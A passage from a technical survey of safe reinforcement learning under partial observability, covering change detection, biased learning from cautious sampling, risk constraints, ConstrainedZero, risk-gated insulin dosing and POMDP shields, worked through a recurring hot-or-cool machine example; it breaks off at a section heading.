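The second threshold closed 40–43% of the gap to the oracle in the larger warehouse and 29–38% in the smaller one. In the larger warehouse, the most informative policy had an information rate of 8.45, against about 3 for the old policy. In the smaller one, the most informative policy had a rate of 1.72, against 1.2 to 1.6 for the old policy, so there was less to gain.

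Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because a single threshold is the special case *A* = *B* and Banerjee and colleagues tuned the thresholds of both methods for the lowest cost. The main finding is therefore the size of the improvement. Indiscriminate exploration would not have achieved it, since ordering at random cost 16,489 in the first case.

In the machine example, the agent faces this trade-off only once it believes the machine is hot. While it is still watching for heat, bold operation is both the most informative action and the most profitable one when the machine is cool.

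### Full shelves reveal demand

Banerjee and colleagues assume that the agent knows both regimes. *Reinforcement Learning With an Abrupt Model Change* (Chen, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. The agent learns an ordering policy by Q-learning, then records the mean and standard deviation of its daily reward over a baseline period. From then on, it runs a CUSUM detector on the reward, ignoring small departures from the mean. When the CUSUM statistic passes the lower of two thresholds, the agent suspends learning and follows an information-gathering policy. If the statistic passes the upper threshold, the agent declares a change and learns a new policy.

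The agent gathers the most information in this problem by keeping the warehouse full. A warehouse with two items left sells two whether customers want two or five, so low stock hides a rise in demand. A full warehouse shows much more of the demand, up to its capacity. The table compares detection delays, in days, for a warehouse that holds five items.

| Mean daily demand, before and after | Delay with full stock | Delay with the learned policy |
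|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1.8 | 96 | 228 |
| 3 to 1 | 17.5 | 22 |
| 2 to 4 | 19 | 175 |
| 2 to 3 | 63 | 344 |

At most about 1% of runs had a false alarm under either policy. Keeping full stock helped most when demand rose, as expected if empty shelves had been hiding the rise. When demand fell from 3 to 1, the learned policy detected the change almost as fast. These delays also depend on how large a departure the detector ignores, and other settings gave different ratios.

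Chen and colleagues call full stock a universal detection policy for inventory problems, but they support this with an intuitive argument and simulations, not a proof. They report that after the change, the agent with two thresholds earned more than the agent with one at almost every point in the run. One weakness is that the algorithm still uses the learned policy's baseline while it fills the warehouse. Holding extra stock costs money even if demand has not changed, so when the detector monitors for a fall in reward, the probe itself can push the statistic towards an alarm. A designer could avoid this by measuring a separate baseline for the probing policy.

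### The hot stove effect

An agent that avoids an action after a bad experience stops getting the evidence that could correct a mistaken impression of it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They show that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against alternatives that at first seem worse than they are, especially risky and new ones.

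Suppose the machine's damage again comes as rare losses of 300, but the agent now sees each loss at once. The agent keeps a single estimate of the value of bold operation, without tracking the regime, and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new reward from bold operation. If the estimate is 1 when a loss occurs, it drops to −29. About 38 bold steps in a cool machine would bring it back above 0.4, the value of caution. But if the agent picks a random action on 5% of steps and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimated value, it is now bold on only 2.5% of steps, so recovery takes about 1,500 steps even if the machine stays cool.

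Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that taking a smaller sample after a bad start is enough to produce the effect, even without complete avoidance. In his example, payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner samples two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The average of all the sampled payoffs has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative in about 59% of cases.

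To see why, compare two learners sampling an option whose true mean payoff is 0. The first learner's initial two payoffs average +1, and the second's average −1. The first takes ten more samples, so its expected final average is 0.17. The second takes only one more, so its expected final average is −0.67. Both compute their averages correctly, but the early bad payoffs keep more weight in the final average than the early good ones. The bias shrinks as both learners collect more data. Denrell also proves the bias for learners that weight recent payoffs more heavily, as Q-learning with a constant learning rate does.

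A Bayesian learner takes its sample size into account, which removes the bias from the average belief but still leaves most learners pessimistic. Suppose that each of many learners faces its own alternative, whose true mean comes from a bell curve centred on zero, and that every learner knows this. Denrell proves that their average belief remains exactly zero even if each takes more samples after a good start. But with the same sampling rule and a variance of 1 among the true means, 53.4% of learners end up with a belief below zero when the payoff variance is 1, and 57.7% do when it is 5. These pessimists have seen less data than the optimists, so their beliefs stay closer to zero and the average stays at zero.

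Caution therefore does not distort the belief, on average, of an agent with the correct filter. On steps where the filter assigns "hot" a probability of 0.9, the machine is hot 90% of the time, whichever policy chose the actions. Caution only slows the correction of the belief in the other 10% of cases. But if the prior or the switching model is too pessimistic, this is no longer guaranteed, and the agent may avoid the actions that would expose the error.

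Denrell and March note that learning more slowly or remembering less reliably reduces the bias, but also keeps the learner longer with options that really are bad. *Hot Stove Effect*, an online summary of this research, describes how friends and employers counter the bias by exposing people to activities they would otherwise have avoided. A scheduled inspection, or a second machine that someone else runs less cautiously, could do the same for the agent.

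### Records without accidents

The opposite error is to take a run without accidents as proof of safety when the agent never entered the conditions that would have revealed the danger. Cautious operation causes no damage in either regime, so a thousand cautious steps without damage are equally probable whether the machine is hot or cool (a likelihood ratio of 1). The record therefore contains no evidence about the regime apart from what the light shows, and no evidence about the harm bold operation would do.

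Even relevant experience can be weak evidence when accidents are rare. If a bold step in a hot machine causes a loss with probability 0.01, an agent that takes 100 such steps has a 37% chance of seeing no loss.

After *n* independent trials without an accident, the 95% upper limit on the accident rate is about 3/*n*. Suppose a log covers 10,000 accident-free steps, but the machine was both hot and running boldly on only 100 of them. Using all 10,000 steps would give a limit of about 0.03% for those conditions, but only the 100 steps taken in them are relevant, so the correct limit is about 3%.

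A good policy can produce misleading records. The oracle runs the machine boldly only when the machine is cool, so its log contains thousands of bold steps and no damage. An agent that learned from this log without knowing the regime would conclude that bold operation is always safe, and would run the machine boldly even when it isn't cool.

The warning light can mislead in a similar way if the filter ignores the action. Suppose the agent turns cautious in a hot machine, but its filter still uses the rate for bold operation, under which the light shows on half of all hot steps. Under cautious operation the light shows on only a quarter of them, so the filter gains 0.123 nats per step of false evidence that the machine has cooled. The agent's belief that the machine is hot falls from 0.9 to 0.2 in fewer than 30 steps, and it returns to bold operation while the machine may well still be hot.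 The filter must use the observation model for the action taken, and a designer who judges safety from a log needs to know the actions and conditions as well as the outcomes.

### Paying to observe

Some actions serve only to gather information. In the tiger problem, a standard POMDP example, an agent faces two closed doors. Opening one gives a reward of 10, and opening the other, which has a tiger behind it, gives −100. Listening gives −1 and correctly indicates the safe door 85% of the time. Opening a door without listening has an expected reward of −45. After listening once, the agent is 85% sure which door is safe, but opening that door still has an expected reward of −6.5. After two sounds that agree, the expected reward of opening the door rises to 6.7. The agent should therefore listen at least twice before opening a door.

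Listening always carries the same penalty and never disturbs the tiger. The penalty for a bold probe of the machine is harder to estimate because it is largest when the machine is hot, and the agent doesn't know whether it is.

In *When to Localize?*, Shek, Torshizi and colleagues have the designer set a limit on risk instead of a penalty for each observation. In their example, an underwater robot can find its exact position only by surfacing, which interrupts its search. If it surfaces too rarely, its position estimate drifts and it may hit an obstacle. The robot has to surface as few times as possible while keeping the probability of failure below the limit.

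RiskRL tracks the robot's position with a particle filter. At each step, a recurrent network receives the fraction of particles in collision and the distance to the goal, then chooses to move or localise. Each localisation lowers the reward by 1. A second term in the reward favours staying out of failure states. Training increases this term's weight when the policy fails too often and reduces it when the policy is safer than required, so the designer doesn't have to set the trade-off between collisions and localisations by hand.

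In the simulations, each move had a 20% chance of going astray, and the limit on failure was 40%. On the training map, RiskRL reached the goal in 93% of runs. A fixed routine of localising after every three moves did equally well with fewer localisations. On an unfamiliar, more complex map, RiskRL's success rate was 13% higher than the fixed routine's, with a similar number of localisations. A planner that localised whenever the estimated probability of failure crossed a threshold succeeded in only 21% of runs on that map. One likely reason is that the warning comes late if particles are already in collision. The results suggest that learning when to observe is most useful when conditions vary, and that a simple schedule can be enough on a familiar route.

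Measuring the environment can also change it. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, study an agent that can measure the hidden state exactly, but may make later states worse by doing so. At each step, the agent decides whether to measure and then chooses its ordinary action. They split the advantage of measuring into two parts. The first is the value of knowing the state when acting, instead of relying on a belief about it. This is never negative because the agent could ignore the measurement. The second is the effect of the measurement itself on the future, which may be negative.

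For the machine, an exact reading is worth 0.48 on the current step at a belief of 0.2, where the agent's two actions look about equally good. At a belief of 0.9 it is worth only 0.06, because the agent would probably stay cautious whatever the reading showed. The reading's total value is higher, since the regime usually lasts many more steps.

Measurement also makes learning easier. Gao and colleagues prove that when the reward depends only on the visible part of the state, having the option to measure exactly guarantees a strong form of the weakly revealing condition, which rules out problems like the combination lock.

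The algorithm was tested on simulations built from the data of 42 participants in HeartSteps, a programme that encourages physical activity. Each day, the agent decides whether to suggest a walk and whether to survey the user about their commitment to being active, which is the hidden state. Too many suggestions or surveys reduce the user's engagement, which makes later suggestions less effective. The agent also sees a noisy signal that doesn't require a survey, such as how often the user is active without prompting. A particle filter estimates both the user's commitment and the model's unknown parameters.

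When surveys did no harm, always sending one worked best, and the active agent did nearly as well. When they did harm, the result depended on how strong the harm was and how much the hidden state mattered. The active agent did significantly better than the alternatives in some scenarios where the user's commitment could change which action was best. In others, never sending a survey was best because the active agent first had to learn that surveys were harmful, although its reward later grew faster. The paper's labels for the two levels of harm contradict each other, so it is hard to say exactly when never sending a survey becomes the better choice. Without the free signal, the agent that never sent surveys did much worse.

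Gao and colleagues also distinguish measuring a hidden state from measuring an unknown reward. An agent learning an action's average reward can eventually stop measuring, because its estimate becomes accurate and stays that way. A hidden state keeps changing, so even an agent with a perfect model may have to keep measuring it.

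## Choosing actions when the danger is uncertain

An agent must choose between a bold step and a cautious one using *p*, its belief that the machine is hot. A bold step earns 1 − 3*p* on average and a cautious step earns 0.4. These are equal when *p* = 0.2, so the agent should take the bold step only while *p* is below 0.2.

This caution threshold depends on the losses from the two possible mistakes. Being cautious in a cool machine loses 0.6, and being bold in a hot one loses 2.4. The second loss is four times the first, so the agent should be bold only when "cool" is more than four times as probable as "hot". In general, the threshold is 0.6 divided by the expected damage. If the damage were 30 instead of 3, the threshold would be 0.02. If the damage were above about 180, the agent would never be bold, because its belief that the machine is hot never falls below 0.0033, even after a long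 run of dark steps.

### Acting on the most likely regime

An agent that acts on the most likely regime stays bold until its belief that the machine is hot reaches 0.5. After the three warnings in the earlier example, that belief is 0.458, so the agent treats the machine as cool. A bold step then earns −0.37 on average, which is 0.77 less than a cautious one. In a hot machine, the belief takes about six more steps to reach 0.5 than to reach 0.2, and the agent is bold on all of those extra steps.

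Over a long run the mistake is less serious than this suggests. With a continuous signal of about the same strength in place of the light, as in the calculation of the error floor, the agent earns an average of about 0.82 per step with the 0.2 threshold and 0.80 with the 0.5 threshold. The difference is small because the belief is rarely between 0.2 and 0.5. But with damage of 30, acting on the most likely regime would lose about 0.1 per step, while constant caution would still earn 0.4.

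### What a late alarm costs

In a hot machine, the oracle earns 0.4 per step and a bold agent earns −2, so each step of delay reduces reward by 2.4. A filter that takes 14 steps to reach the threshold loses about 34 per hot spell, and an alarm that takes 31 steps loses about 74. These losses fall to about 32 and 64 because some spells end before the agent would have noticed them.

Needless caution loses less reward. The 14-step filter raises a false alarm about once every 200 cool steps and loses 2 or 3 each time, for a total of about 6 over an average cool spell. After the machine cools, the filter's belief that it is hot takes about 24 steps to fall from 0.96 to 0.2, which loses another 14 at 0.6 per step.

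The slower alarm has only one false alarm per 1,000 cool steps, which lowers the cost of each cool spell by about 5 but raises the cost of each hot spell by 32. The faster alarm is therefore clearly better for an agent that only has to switch to cautious operation. If every alarm also calls out an engineer, the slower alarm is better when a call-out costs more than about 14, because it avoids about two false alarms per cool spell.

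### Planning over future beliefs

The one-step rule ignores the future. For the original machine this loses nothing, because the agent's actions affect neither the regime nor the light, so its future beliefs do not depend on what it does now. In general, an agent has to compare actions by their immediate reward plus the value of the beliefs they lead to:

*V*(*b*) = max over actions of [*R*(*b*, *a*) + *γ* E *V*(*b′*)].

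*R*(*b*, *a*) is the reward averaged over the belief *b*, *γ* is a discount factor, and *b′* is the next belief, which is random because the next signal is random. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) describes how to simulate one such step. The planner draws a hidden state from the belief, moves it forward with the transition model, draws a signal from the observation model and updates the belief.

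Suppose bold operation doubled the chance that a cool machine heats up, from 0.002 to 0.004 per step. A hot spell reduces the agent's total reward by roughly 90, counting the late alarm, the cautious steps and the late return to boldness. The extra 0.002 chance therefore lowers expected reward by about 0.18 per bold step in a cool machine, and the advantage of boldness there falls from 0.6 to 0.42. The caution threshold falls to 0.42 / (0.42 + 2.4), or about 0.15. Planning can also raise the threshold, for example when a bold step serves as a probe.

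### Ways to state a safety demand

So far, damage has been part of the reward. A designer may prefer to set a separate limit on damage and have the agent maximize reward within that limit.

**Expected cost.** The most common limit is on the average total cost. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, with later costs discounted. An agent can meet such a limit by adding a penalty *λ* per unit of cost and raising *λ* until the average cost is low enough. In the machine example, raising *λ* only lowers the caution threshold. Setting *λ* = 1 makes damage count double, which lowers the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 and the expected damage from about 0.064 to about 0.045 per step. The average reward falls only from 0.82 to 0.81.

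A limit on expected cost does not control how the harm is distributed. Taking one bold step in a hot machine in each of 100 runs has the same expected cost as taking 100 such steps in one run and none in the others. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, object to averaged constraints because a very safe moment can offset a very dangerous one.

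Moss and colleagues instead use a **chance constraint**, which limits the probability that any failure happens during a run. Aviation engineers already state safety targets this way. If any bold step in a hot machine counts as a failure, an agent that starts with a cool machine and a limit of 5% can take only about 25 bold steps. After that, the probability that the machine has heated up during one of them exceeds the limit. This definition makes the limit impractical for a machine that must run for months. If only a breakage counts, and it has probability 0.01 per bold step in a hot machine, the agent using the 0.2 threshold has just under a 20% chance of a breakage in 1,000 steps.

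A chance constraint treats a run with one failure the same as a run with fifty. Once a failure has happened, the constraint gives the agent no reason to avoid another.

**Entropic risk measure.** This measure replaces the average total reward *R* with

(1/*θ*) ln E[*e*^(*θR*)].

Zhang, Chen and Huang (2024) explain in *Provably Efficient Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Observation* that a negative *θ* makes the agent risk-averse. The exponential then gives bad outcomes much more weight than good ones. For a single decision about the machine, *θ* = −1 lowers the caution threshold from 0.2 to 0.043.

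Unlike an expected-cost limit, the entropic measure distinguishes steady damage from rare disasters with the same expected damage. With *θ* = −0.1 and a steady damage of 3, the threshold is 0.18. If the damage is instead a loss of 300 with probability 0.01, the threshold falls below one in a trillion, and the agent is never bold.

This sensitivity makes learning harder, because rare bad runs dominate the average and the agent has to see enough of them. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the total loss during learning that contains the factor (*e*^(|*θ*|*H*) − 1)/(|*θ*|*H*), where *H* is the length of an episode. With *θ* = −0.1 and 100 steps, this factor is about 2,200, compared with 1 for an agent indifferent to risk. Their agent also sees the true hidden states after each episode, an advantage many real agents lack.

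### What passes when the belief is wrong

A planner that checks a risk limit against its own belief can exceed the limit if that belief is wrong. If the filter assumes a heating probability of 0.0002 when the true value is 0.002, the planner would allow about 256 bold steps under the 5% chance constraint instead of 25, and the true chance of failure would be 40%.

Zhitnikov and Indelman avoid averaging by requiring the probability of safety to meet a set minimum under every belief the agent might reach in its plan. Their planner discards any action that leads to a belief below this minimum. For the machine, a minimum of 0.8 at each bold step reproduces the caution threshold of 0.2. But they acknowledge that "dangerous" in their method means believed to be dangerous. An agent that assigns "hot" a probability of 0.05 passes the check even if the machine is hot.

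An advantage of an expected-cost limit is that an agent that can measure the actual cost during training can use those measurements to adjust *λ*, and a wrong belief shows up as a cost above the limit. This does not help when only an inspection would reveal the damage and none takes place, or when conditions change after training.

The entropic measure gives some protection against a moderately wrong belief. For negative *θ*, it equals the lowest value, over all alternative probability distributions, of the average reward plus a penalty of 1/|*θ*| times the alternative's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the agent's own distribution. The filter with the heating probability ten times too low needs a threshold of about 0.024, and setting *θ* = −1 gives 0.043, which makes up for most of the error. But if the belief gives a danger zero probability, every alternative that includes it has an infinite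 penalty, so the danger doesn't affect the measure.

### ConstrainedZero

Estimating the probability of failure over a long future takes a lot of computation, because the planner has to simulate many sequences of signals and belief updates. ConstrainedZero learned to estimate this probability in advance. It extended BetaZero, an earlier planner that searches over beliefs with the help of a neural network. BetaZero's network took the mean and standard deviation of the belief and output an estimate of future reward and a suggested action. Moss and colleagues added a third output, the probability that the run would eventually fail.

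To train this output, they ran many simulated episodes and labeled each step by whether a failure followed. During planning, Monte Carlo tree search simulated possible futures, running more simulations for promising actions. For each action, the search combined the probability *f* of failing immediately with the network's estimate *f′* of failing later, using *f* + (1 − *f*)*f′* with an optional discount on the second term.

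The formula assumes that failing now and failing later are independent, but they aren't when the hidden regime persists. Suppose an agent believes there is a 20% chance that the machine is hot and takes two bold steps without the regime switching between them. The formula gives a 36% chance that at least one step happens in a hot machine, but the true chance is 20%, because either both steps do or neither does. Here the formula overestimates the risk. Summarizing the belief by its mean and standard deviation is a more worrying simplification, because they can't show whether the belief has two separate peaks.

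ConstrainedZero's planner normally chose only among actions whose estimated failure probability was below a threshold. A fixed threshold might rule out every action, so the planner adjusted the threshold during the search. It raised the threshold when an estimate was above it and lowered the threshold slightly when an estimate was below it, always keeping it high enough for at least one action to qualify. The rule comes from adaptive conformal inference, a method related to conformal calibration that updates its threshold as new results arrive.

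Moss and colleagues tested the method on three problems, with 100 runs each. In LightDark, an agent has to stop near a point on a line, but its position sensor works well only near a light some distance away. The other two problems were avoiding aircraft collisions and storing carbon dioxide underground without leaks.

| Problem | Target failure rate | Failure rate, adaptive | Return, adaptive | Failure rate, fixed | Return, fixed |
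|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 0.01 | 0.01 | 13.07 | 0.66 | 27.47 |
| Collision avoidance | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.74 | 0.03 | −1.00 |
| Carbon storage | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.62 | 0.69 | 6.18 |

Surprisingly, the stricter, fixed threshold produced far more failures. A plausible reason is that the implementation gave every action above the threshold a score of zero. When all actions were above it, slightly risky and very risky actions received the same score, so the search could not favor the safer ones.

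The adaptive results are consistent with the targets, but 100 runs are too few to confirm a failure rate of 1%. One failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and zero failures are compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. The comparison with BetaZero on LightDark is more convincing. BetaZero balanced reward against a penalty for failure, and none of the penalties tried gave as good a combination of reward and safety.

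The failure estimate was not enough by itself to choose good actions. An agent that looked one step ahead and chose the action with the lowest estimated failure probability failed in 80% of LightDark runs. It never failed in carbon storage, but it also earned nothing.

Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the threshold may cause deviations from the target when the planner relies on approximations. Zhitnikov and Indelman add that the network learns entirely in simulation, so its error on real data that differ from the simulated data is unknown.

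### Learning under a cost limit from short histories

ConstrainedZero needs a simulator and a filter. Zaccaria and colleagues studied an agent that has neither and learns from interaction, using only its last *l* actions and *l* + 1 signals. Their method treats each such window as a state, as Golowich and colleagues do in planning. It alternates between improving the policy for a given penalty *λ* and adjusting *λ* to meet the cost limit.

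Their guarantee needs a strong form of filter stability, in which the difference between two agents' beliefs must shrink by at least a factor of 1 − *κ* whenever they take the same action and receive the same signal. The cool-or-hot machine violates this condition, because a warning moves beliefs of 0.01 and 0.05 to about 0.03 and 0.12, which widens the difference from 0.04 to 0.09. Zaccaria and colleagues note that their results extend to a weaker condition, in which the difference only has to shrink over several steps. Even so, a known way to verify the one-step condition requires the hidden state to change quickly relative to the information in the signals, which a slowly varying danger does not do.

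Under their assumption, replacing the full history with a window changes the expected reward and the expected cost of any policy by at most

2(1 − *κ*)^*l* / (1 − *γ*)².

This error comes from what the window leaves out, so more data does not reduce it. If the difference between beliefs halves at each step and the discount factor is 0.9, the bound is 12.5 for *l* = 4, which is useless because the total cost can't exceed 10. For *l* = 10 the bound is about 0.2. But the number of possible windows grows exponentially with *l*. With five signals and four actions, there are 800,000 full windows for *l* = 4 and about 50 trillion for *l* = 10.

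A designer can set the learner's cost limit below the real one by the amount of the bound, so that any policy that meets the stricter limit in the window model also meets the real limit. The stricter limit lowers the reward, and it can be met only if some policy has a cost far enough below the real limit. It doesn't remove the errors in estimating costs from data, which also depend partly on the window length.

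The guarantee covers the average over all the policies tried during learning, so some policies may exceed the limit while others stay well below it. Zaccaria and colleagues stress that the guarantee does not cover the last policy, which is the one a designer would normally deploy.

The method was tested on a 7 × 7 grid where the agent tries to reach a goal without entering unsafe cells. The agent sees one of five signals, such as "near-hazard", and 10% of the time the signal is picked at random. The limit on the discounted cost was 0.692. The table shows averages over 10,000 rounds of learning. These results use exact calculations instead of estimates from data, and don't apply the stricter limit.

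| *l* | Average reward | Average cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.89 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3.18 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 0.24 |

Longer windows gave higher reward and lower cost, as the theory predicts. But even at *l* = 4, the average cost was about a third above the limit. A planner that tracked the full belief earned a reward of 3.43 and stayed within the limit. In a separate test with *l* = 3, a stricter limit reduced both cost and reward.

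### Predicting near-term danger without a belief

For some decisions, an agent only needs to know whether the hidden variable makes a given action likely to cause harm soon. In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a controller that predicts this directly. It summarises recent signals and actions, then estimates the risk *ρ*(*a*) of entering an unsafe region soon after each possible action *a*.

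The controller also has several networks that estimate the long-run value of each action. If *Q*⁺ is the highest of these estimates and *Q*⁻ the lowest, the action's score is

(1 − *ρ*)*Q*⁺ + *ρQ*⁻.

The controller rules out every action with a predicted risk above a threshold, normally 0.25, and takes the remaining action with the highest score. If none remains, it takes the action with the lowest predicted risk.

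Suppose the networks' estimates range from 4 to 10 for a large dose of a drug and from 8.5 to 9 for a small dose. At a predicted risk of 0.02, the small dose scores 8.99. The large dose scores 9.4 if its predicted risk is 0.1, so the agent chooses it. If its predicted risk is 0.2, it scores 8.8, and the agent chooses the small dose. But when the networks all give an action the same value, the score is that value whatever the risk. Any caution then has to come from the threshold and from a penalty for predicted risk during training.

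The main test was insulin dosing in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. Every three minutes the controller received a glucose reading and chose a dose, without data on what the patient had eaten or how earlier insulin was still acting. After a month of simulated training, Liu and colleagues evaluated it for 14 simulated days on 10 virtual patients. The table shows the percentage of time that glucose was in the target range, the percentage below 70 mg/dL, and the percentage above 180 mg/dL. PID is a classical feedback controller, and PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

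| Method | Adults: in range | Below 70 | Above 180 | Adolescents: in range | Below 70 | Above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-gated | 82.0 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 71.6 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| PID | 80.4 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 66.6 | 20.3 | 13.1 |
| PPO | 77.3 | 2.2 | 20.5 | 65.7 | 13.8 | 20.5 |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0 | 1.9 | 22.1 | 66.3 | 13.3 | 20.4 |
| POMDP planner | 74.4 | 11.6 | 14.0 | 56.9 | 10.0 | 33.1 |

The risk-gated controller had the most time in range in both groups. It ran about ten times faster than the POMDP planner, though the other methods were faster than both. Among adults, it led PID by 1.6 points, with standard deviations of 12 points for the risk-gated controller and 19 for PID. Ten patients are too few to show which is better.

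PID had less high glucose in both groups. Among adults, PPO, Safe-PPO and a third learning method, Safe-DQN, had about half as much low glucose, which is the more immediate danger. Over 14 days, 4.2% is about 14 hours below 70 mg/dL, compared with a little over 6 hours for Safe-PPO. Among adolescents, the POMDP planner had slightly less low glucose. Liu and colleagues rank the methods by their average place on the three measures, which puts the risk-gated controller first but gives low glucose no extra weight.

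The controller's predicted risk had a correlation of 0.998 with the risk calculated afterwards. Both figures use the same risk formula and differ only in the next glucose reading, so the correlation shows that the controller predicts that reading well, but not that the formula measures the danger to a patient.

The controller was also tested on two simulated navigation tasks. In one, its safety cost was 37, compared with 110 for PPO, but its reward was also lower, at 5.4 compared with 11.4. Two other methods had lower safety costs than the controller, but their average reward was negative.

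### When near-term risk is enough

For the cool-or-hot machine, the agent needs only the near-term risk to choose well. This risk, the chance that a bold step happens in a hot machine, equals the belief *p*, and the best policy is to refuse bold steps when it exceeds 0.2. But estimating the risk accurately takes as much memory as tracking the belief, so an agent limited to the last four signals still earns only about 0.68 per step.

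In its main settings, the glucose controller uses a 24-minute window, but injected insulin acts for hours. Liu and colleagues therefore added a running total of past doses in which older doses count less. This total tracks a slow hidden quantity that the window would miss, and they could build it because they knew how insulin wears off. They also added fixed rules that withhold insulin when glucose is clearly low or falling. Because of these additions, the good results don't show that recent readings and a learned risk estimate would be enough by themselves.

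When danger builds slowly, the controller can fail even if its predictions are correct. Suppose bold operation heats a machine by 0.05 degrees per step, and the temperature keeps rising at that rate for 20 steps after the agent turns cautious. Once the temperature is within 1 degree of the limit, the agent can't stop it from getting there. A predictor with a 10-step horizon gives no warning until the temperature is within 0.5 degrees, 10 steps too late. By then every action leads to a violation, so choosing the one with the lowest predicted risk doesn't help.

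Small risks can also add up. If the agent accepts a 1% chance of a breakage at every step, it stays far below a threshold of 0.25 each time, but the chance of at least one breakage in 100 steps is 63%. A chance constraint over the whole run would apply to this total probability.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a near-term risk estimate can't always contain all the information in a full belief. Their theory assumes that the influence of older history fades exponentially as the window gets longer. A designer who expects a slow build-up can extend the prediction beyond the time the system needs to recover, or give the controller an explicit estimate of the accumulating quantity, as Liu and colleagues did for insulin.

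## Safeguards for a poor estimate and tests of the whole agent

An agent's belief can be wrong because the signals are weak, the model is wrong or training never produced a proper belief. Some safeguards therefore do not require an accurate probability. A strict shield, for example, needs only a list of the hidden states that are still possible.

### Shields that track possible states

A shield is a safety filter computed from a model of the environment. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) distinguishes a pre-shield, which removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, from a post-shield, which checks the chosen action and may replace it. Either kind interferes minimally if it blocks only actions that would make it impossible to guarantee safety.

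Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built shields for POMDPs that use only whether each probability in the belief is zero. This is enough because the probability of ever entering a forbidden state must be exactly zero, which rules out even a one-in-a-million chance.

Suppose an agent controls a water tank that has levels 1, 2 and 3 and overflows at level 4. Pumping leaves the level unchanged or raises it by one. Draining lowers it by one, unless it is already at 1. The agent sees only a float switch, which reads "high" at levels 3 and 4 and "normal" at levels 1 and 2.

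To update the set of possible levels, the agent lists every level its action could have led to from any level in the old set, then removes those that can't produce the new reading. The table shows the sets that can follow each action.

| Possible levels now | After pumping | After draining |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | {1, 2} | {1} |
| {1, 2} | {1, 2} or {3} | {1} |
| {2} | {2} or {3} | {1} |
| {3} | {3, 4} | {2} |

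The program that computes the shield first marks every set containing level 4 as losing. It then forbids each action that could lead to a losing set and marks any set with no permitted action left as losing too. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes. For this tank, the shield forbids only pumping from {3}.

The repetition matters if the drain can jam at level 3 and let the water keep rising. No action is then safe in {3}, so {3} becomes a losing set. On its next pass, the program also forbids pumping in {2} and {1, 2}, because pumping there could lead to {3}. The agent may then pump only when the level is certainly 1.

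If instead the drain works but the float switch sometimes sticks on "normal", pumping from {1, 2} can lead to {1, 2, 3}. The agent must then drain before it can pump again. The shield is the same whether the switch sticks once in two readings or once in a million.

### What the experiments found

Carr and colleagues tested their shields on six grid problems, such as crossing a map with limited fuel or escaping from a faster robot. The table gives the number of safety violations, averaged over the six problems. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation in each.

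| Use of the shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The zeros confirm that the software works, but the theory guarantees them when the shield's model has the same possible transitions as the simulator. The last row is more surprising because it suggests that an agent can learn most of the caution a shield enforces, though the agent still occasionally broke the rule once the shield was removed.

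Shields also sped up learning in some problems. In a maze with traps, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it reached the goal in about 47 steps on average. But a shield does not steer an agent towards its goal. In the escape problem, a random agent escaped only 8% of the time with a shield, compared with about 1% without one.

Engesser, Le Marre and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Integration of Epistemic Logic and Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler shield in a grid with two hidden monsters that give off a smell in neighbouring squares. The agent could enter a square only if it could deduce that no monster was there. It never died and had the best overall score, but it took more steps to reach the goal. Because the monsters never move, a square known to be safe stays safe.

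Each additional hidden state can double the number of possible sets of states, so computing a shield for a larger model can take much more computation. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a map, and computes a shield for each. Each part includes the states just across its border so that its shield can check moves that leave the part. The agent may take only actions that all the partial shields permit.

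Dividing the problem into parts reduced the computing time from 598 seconds to 55 for a maze with 101 states, but increased it from 1 second to 2 for one with 37 states. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu claim that the method handles problems two orders of magnitude larger than before. Among the problems whose full number of states they list, the largest solved in parts has 49,235 states and the largest solved whole has 10,368, a factor of about five. They chose the divisions by hand.

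### A strict shield for the machine

If a strict shield must prevent every bold step while the cool-or-hot machine is hot, it forbids bold operation permanently. The machine can turn hot at any step, and both regimes can produce either signal, so the hot regime is always possible. The agent therefore earns 0.4 per step, less than the 0.5 it would earn by always being bold and about half of what it would earn by acting on its belief.

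A better sensor would help only if it could give some signal that a hot machine cannot produce. A hard physical limit on how soon damage can begin could also help. Suppose bold operation does no damage until the machine has been hot for 20 steps, and an inspection shows the regime with certainty. The shield could then permit about 20 bold steps after each inspection that finds the machine cool, before requiring caution or another inspection.

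Deleting unlikely transitions from the model would make the shield less strict, but it would also remove the guarantee that the agent never takes a bold step in a hot machine. For example, if "hot" dropped out of the set whenever its probability fell below 0.01, the agent could be bold much of the time, but the shield would again depend on the belief.

### When the model omits a real transition

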